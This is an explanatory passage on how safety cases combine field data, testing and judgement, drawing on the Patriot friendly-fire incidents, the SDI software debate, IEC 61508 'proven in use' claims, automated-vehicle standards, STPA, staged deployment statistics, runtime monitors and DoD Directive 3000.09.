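Twelve years after the clock error at Dhahran, the Patriot air-defence system was used in combat against Iraq again and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

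The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The software's criteria were broader than the threat from Iraq justified because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew, who believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

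A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's wartime performance in 2005. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers expected. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

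That ratio affects how likely an alarm is to be genuine. Suppose the software never misses a real missile but mistakes a friendly aircraft for one on one sortie in 1,000, an error rate invented for illustration. In a war with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, there would be about one false alarm for 1,000 real ones, and an operator who always trusted the software would almost always be right. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, there would be 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 18 percent of alarms would be genuine. Trusting the software would therefore be reasonable only in the first war, even though it is equally accurate in both.

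The failure rate in combat also depends on the denominator. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but more than one for every five missiles engaged. Some 60 Patriot units were monitoring the same airspace, so each sortie could give several of them a chance to make a mistake. The task force pointed out that even a very unlikely error could then be expected to happen.

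The task force found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

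## Safety arguments that combine field data with other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It combines test results, some field data, an analysis of the design and a good deal of expert judgement to help someone decide whether the system may enter service. The developer of a delivery drone might claim that it can safely fly over a city in winds of up to 30 km/h, and divide this into smaller claims about motors, gusts and navigation. Flight records might support the claim about motors, and wind-tunnel tests the one about gusts. The argument often fails where evidence is linked to a claim, for example if the motors' good flight records come from a cooler city than the one where the drone will fly.

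### The missile-defence software dispute

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, and direct weapons on the ground and in orbit. David Parnas, a computer scientist with years of experience with military aircraft software, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing, but resigned in June 1985.

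Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust missile-defense software. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Large systems had always been tested extensively in realistic conditions before entering service, but nobody could stage a nuclear attack as a test. Programmers usually make military software reliable by repairing it in the field (Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam), but a missile war would end before they could repair anything.

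Parnas also doubted that engineers could design the software to keep working after parts of it failed. He had seen this succeed only when four conditions held, none of which held for missile defence: engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

The rest of the panel published its own conclusions that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The report accepts that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system, but points out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

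The group therefore proposed a decentralised defence of small satellite clusters that could each fight alone. Engineers could test one cluster and infer how the whole defence would perform. The group's preliminary simulations suggested that weapons choosing their targets independently would need only about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The group considered the simpler software worth the extra shots.

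The inference from one group to the whole depends on whether the groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 satellite groups, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, at least 60 will almost certainly work. If they all share one weakness, there may be an 80 percent chance that all 100 work and a 20 percent chance that none do. Testing a single group can't distinguish between these cases.

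The Eastport panel's remedy was to buy from different suppliers, whose errors would probably differ. Knight and Leveson's experiment, published the following year, showed that separately written programs can still fail together. Even groups with no shared faults would face the same enemy, and a decoy that fooled one might fool the rest. The panel also wanted to keep some coordination while warheads coasted through space, and conceded that engineers would have to test it by simulation.

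Decentralisation was still an improvement, because it limits how far an error can spread and lets engineers test a complete unit. But it does not answer Parnas's point about the enemy. The 16 hits in 20 tests would be a poor predictor of performance against an opponent with a countermeasure that was absent from all 20.

The two sides were also judging different claims. Parnas assessed the president's goal, which required extremely high confidence that the system would work. Eastport did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Eastport might therefore have accepted a defence that stopped half the warheads, which would fail Parnas's standard. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, complained on the panel's behalf that Parnas was answering his own concerns instead of the panel's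 report.

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the matter, and both Parnas and Seitz sat on the advisory panel. The office's *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90 percent of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. Officials replied that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defences had also entered service without complete system tests. The United States never built the full system, so there is no operating record to settle the question.

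### "Proven in use"

A developer with years of field data may want to present them as proof of safety. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows "proven in use" arguments for existing software. The standard grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 3, a function that runs continuously must have a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

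Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical case. A client wants to use an operating system at level 3 and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. The 3/*N* rule requires 30 million such hours for 95 percent confidence, so the client appears to have more than three times the necessary evidence.

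Ladkin and Littlewood reject this calculation. An operating system's next action can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so a single "input" is the whole sequence of events from start-up to shutdown, including their timing. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The logs therefore cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the client has no practical way to show that future sequences will come from the same distribution.

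They insist that future use must be identical to past use, not just similar. For example, some critical programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. The supplier's logs would probably omit this mode, and the customer may not know it exists. If that combination occasionally occurs in the customer's application, the program will fail there despite its clean record.

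Unfamiliar demands can raise the failure probability by at most their share of all demands, so whether a small difference in use matters depends on the target. If the target is one failure in 1,000 demands, a new input on one demand in 100,000 is almost harmless. For the level 3 target, one hour in a million spent in maintenance mode is already ten times the limit, so showing that the new use is similar to the old is not enough.

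Past records may also not show that a system depends on its surroundings. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not use GPS and had been deliberately designed not to need it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. This short experiment revealed a weakness that no amount of operation with a good GPS signal would have shown.

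Their other conditions are that the chance of failure stays constant, the software starts each run in a known state, and the logs include every failure, even those masked by another failure. A reactor protection system can meet these conditions, but a driverless car that receives road closure updates during the day and new software every few weeks will have difficulty meeting them.

Good development methods do not fill the gap left by field data. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, cites a smart-card project with 0.04 known defects per thousand lines of code, or about four in its 100,000 lines. That is an excellent result, but, as with IBM's software, the number of defects is a poor guide to how often the program will fail. Ladkin advised giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates.

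### What the vehicle standards require

Four standards divide up the safety case for an automated road vehicle. Salako and Muhammad summarise their scope:

| Standard | Main subject | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Rate each hazard, then specify, verify and test hardware and software with matching rigour |
| ISO 21448 | Design limits that cause harm without a fault | Show that sensors and algorithms are adequate for their task, and continue this work after release |
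| ISO/PAS 8800 | Learned components | Extend the two standards above to AI, with evidence for each safety claim about it |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Organise the evidence so that others can scrutinise it before and during deployment |

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The exposure rating is a judgement about the operational profile. If engineers class flooded roads as rare, they may develop the related functions less rigorously, and the design will still reflect that decision when a wet year makes floods common. The exposure rating is also of little use if an attacker can create the situation.

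Monitoring in service can reveal some of these changes. UL 4600 calls for companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. For example, if the argument assumes that remote assistants answer within ten seconds, the company should record how often they take longer. If slow answers became more common, the company would know before anyone was hurt that the argument was failing. This works for gradual changes, but much less well when the assumption fails everywhere in one afternoon, as in the San Francisco blackout.

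### Leveson's hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers put too much emphasis on component reliability, because many accidents happen when every part meets its specification but the parts interact dangerously. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal from the leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software probably mistook the signal for a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still high above the surface. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines must keep the whole system within safe limits.

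Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

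A remote assistant may have to tell a driverless car that has stopped behind a school bus whether to proceed, as happened in Austin. Answering "proceed" is dangerous if children are boarding, or if the answer was correct when sent but arrives five seconds later, after the bus has put out its stop arm. Giving no answer is dangerous if the car is waiting on a railway crossing. Analysts might find that the assistant sees only a blurred picture, or that the car obeys the answer even when its own cameras detect flashing red lights. Engineers can correct both problems without waiting for an accident or estimating how often one would happen.

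Critics reply that a list of hazards gives no estimate of the remaining risk. A team that finds and corrects 40 dangerous cases doesn't know how many it has missed or how often those will occur. Leveson distrusts such estimates for software and human decisions, because a precise number can conceal guesses about causes that nobody understands. But a regulator still has to decide whether a car may carry passengers, and a company has to decide which problem to work on first.

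Ashmore favours numbers for that reason, but concedes that testing against requirements does not reveal mistakes in the requirements, and that his approach leaves out interactions between software and people. Leveson's method is designed to find both kinds of problem. In a safety case, it would be sensible to use her analysis to extend the list of conditions, and then collect data on as many of them as possible.

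### Staged deployment

Companies often begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence this practice can justify. They use the probability of no mishap over a limited future period, because a claim about that is easier to support than a claim of a very low failure rate.

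In their simplest model, the assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, its failure probability could be anything. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference, looking for the least favourable faulty system. Let *x* be the chance that this system would have survived the operation so far, and let the future period be *k* times as long as the past one. After a record without mishaps, the chance of getting through the future period as well is at least the minimum, over all values of *x* between 0 and 1, of

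[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Suppose *P* is 0.9 and a fixed fleet has run for a year without a mishap. For the next five years, *k* is 5 and the minimum is 0.94. It occurs at *x* ≈ 0.69, which describes a system that had a 69 percent chance of surviving the first year but is likely to fail in the next five. The minimum falls there because a much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would be less likely to fail in the next five years.

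The result is very sensitive to *P*. After one good year, an assessor who wants 95 percent confidence in the coming period can look ahead five years with a *P* of 0.92, about ten weeks with a *P* of 0.5, and about two weeks with a *P* of 0.1.

Adding vehicles uses up the horizon faster. If a factory delivers cars at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon after one year falls from five years to

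√(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45 years.

If the company opens a second, identical factory after five years, the horizon immediately drops from 7.2 to 5.8 years, then recovers later if no failures occur. A company can therefore check in advance whether it has enough evidence to support its expansion plans.

Bishop and colleagues think the method best suits machines with limited tasks in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period. A complex driving program probably has dangerous faults, so *P* would have to rest on a simple safety monitor, or on strong evidence that the failure probability is too low to matter over that period. One mishap caused by a design fault reduces confidence to zero, since it disproves the belief that the system has no faults. They consider this reasonable early on, because a serious accident in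 the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres.

The model also requires the vehicle and its use to stay the same. Suppose a fault can cause a failure only on ice, and the fleet has driven only in summer. A car with this fault was certain to survive the past year, so *x* is 1 for the past, but it may be certain to fail in winter. The guaranteed confidence then drops from 94 percent to *P*, the original 90 percent, because the year of driving adds nothing. The 90 percent holds only if the original belief covered ice. If engineers had verified the monitor only for dry roads, the guaranteed confidence for winter is zero.

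An adversary can exploit the gradual expansion by waiting. Ten drones may not be worth attacking, so an adversary that has found a weakness has little reason to reveal it until there are 10,000. The early stages then produce a record with no attacks in it, much as Excalibur's early successes preceded the worst of the Russian jamming. Staging still limits the damage from ordinary faults, but a longer period without attacks is not evidence that the adversary has nothing prepared.

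### Operating limits, monitors and fallbacks

If the data cover only some conditions, an operator can try to keep the system within them. The delivery drone from the first section has a failure probability of 0.00001 in calm air and 0.01 in gusts, or 0.003 overall in a stormy week with gusts on three trips in ten. Suppose the operator now cancels nine in ten of the gusty trips. Of every 100 planned trips, 70 calm and three gusty ones remain, and

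*Q* = (70 × 0.00001 + 3 × 0.01)/73 ≈ 0.0004.

The limit makes the remaining flights about seven times safer, but they are still about 20 times as dangerous as those in an ordinary year. Nearly all the risk comes from the three flights on which the forecast was wrong. An operating limit therefore reduces risk only to the extent that the operator can recognise when conditions exceed it, preferably before takeoff.

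Once a vehicle is moving, the operator can rely on a runtime monitor like the one that Salako and Muhammad analyse. If the monitor rejects a planned movement, a selector can switch to a fallback that brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. The monitor can be much simpler than the software that plans the movements. Bishop and colleagues describe one that uses lidar to detect a fixed obstacle and brakes if the vehicle approaches it too fast. In a factory, engineers have a fair chance of verifying that function thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues warn that in city traffic, however, dangerous situations may be too complex for simple detection, and braking may not be the right response.

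Ashmore suggests testing a simple monitor on every input that should trigger its safe action, if there are only a few million such inputs. This could establish that the software always requests a stop when its requirements specify one. It would not show how often the monitor stops the vehicle unnecessarily, which Ashmore also asks assessors to consider.

Unnecessary stops can cancel the benefit. Suppose a car's planner makes a fatal error on one trip in 100,000. A monitor catches 90 percent of these errors but also stops the car needlessly on one trip in 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

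| Where the car stops | Chance that a stop causes a fatal crash | Fatal crashes per million trips, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 |
| Freeway lane | 1 in 100 | About 11 |

Without the monitor, there would be ten fatal crashes per million trips on either the street or the freeway. The monitor makes the car about ten times safer on the street but slightly more dangerous on the freeway. Heavy rain could increase the danger by causing more false alarms and giving other drivers less time to see a stationary car.

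Some machines can't stop as soon as they detect a fault. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and Ariane 5's guidance units destroyed the rocket by shutting down when they detected an error. Fallbacks also need to work when a whole fleet uses them at once, since hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets. An opponent who cannot make a car crash may instead trigger its fallback repeatedly to keep it out of service.

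### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department applies some of the same ideas to weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version requires developers to verify and test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons rigorously. The tests must show that a weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use realistic and practicable countermeasures.

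The directive addresses the weakness that Parnas identified in 1985, but it leaves testers to decide which countermeasures are realistic. Excalibur met its accuracy requirement under jamming at Yuma, but its hit rate still collapsed in Ukraine. The directive sets no general failure probability or minimum number of trials, so a weapon's approval alone does not show how strong the evidence was. Testers who try to defeat the weapon can find weaknesses that a scripted test would miss, though a real opponent will have more time and may know things the testers do not.

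The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. If jamming prevents it from getting instructions, it must break off. This usually protects bystanders when the weapon is an attack drone, but if a system defending a barracks against an incoming missile breaks off, the people inside may be killed.

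Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt, including certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely in wartime, when a weapon may face countermeasures that its developers have had no time to test it against.
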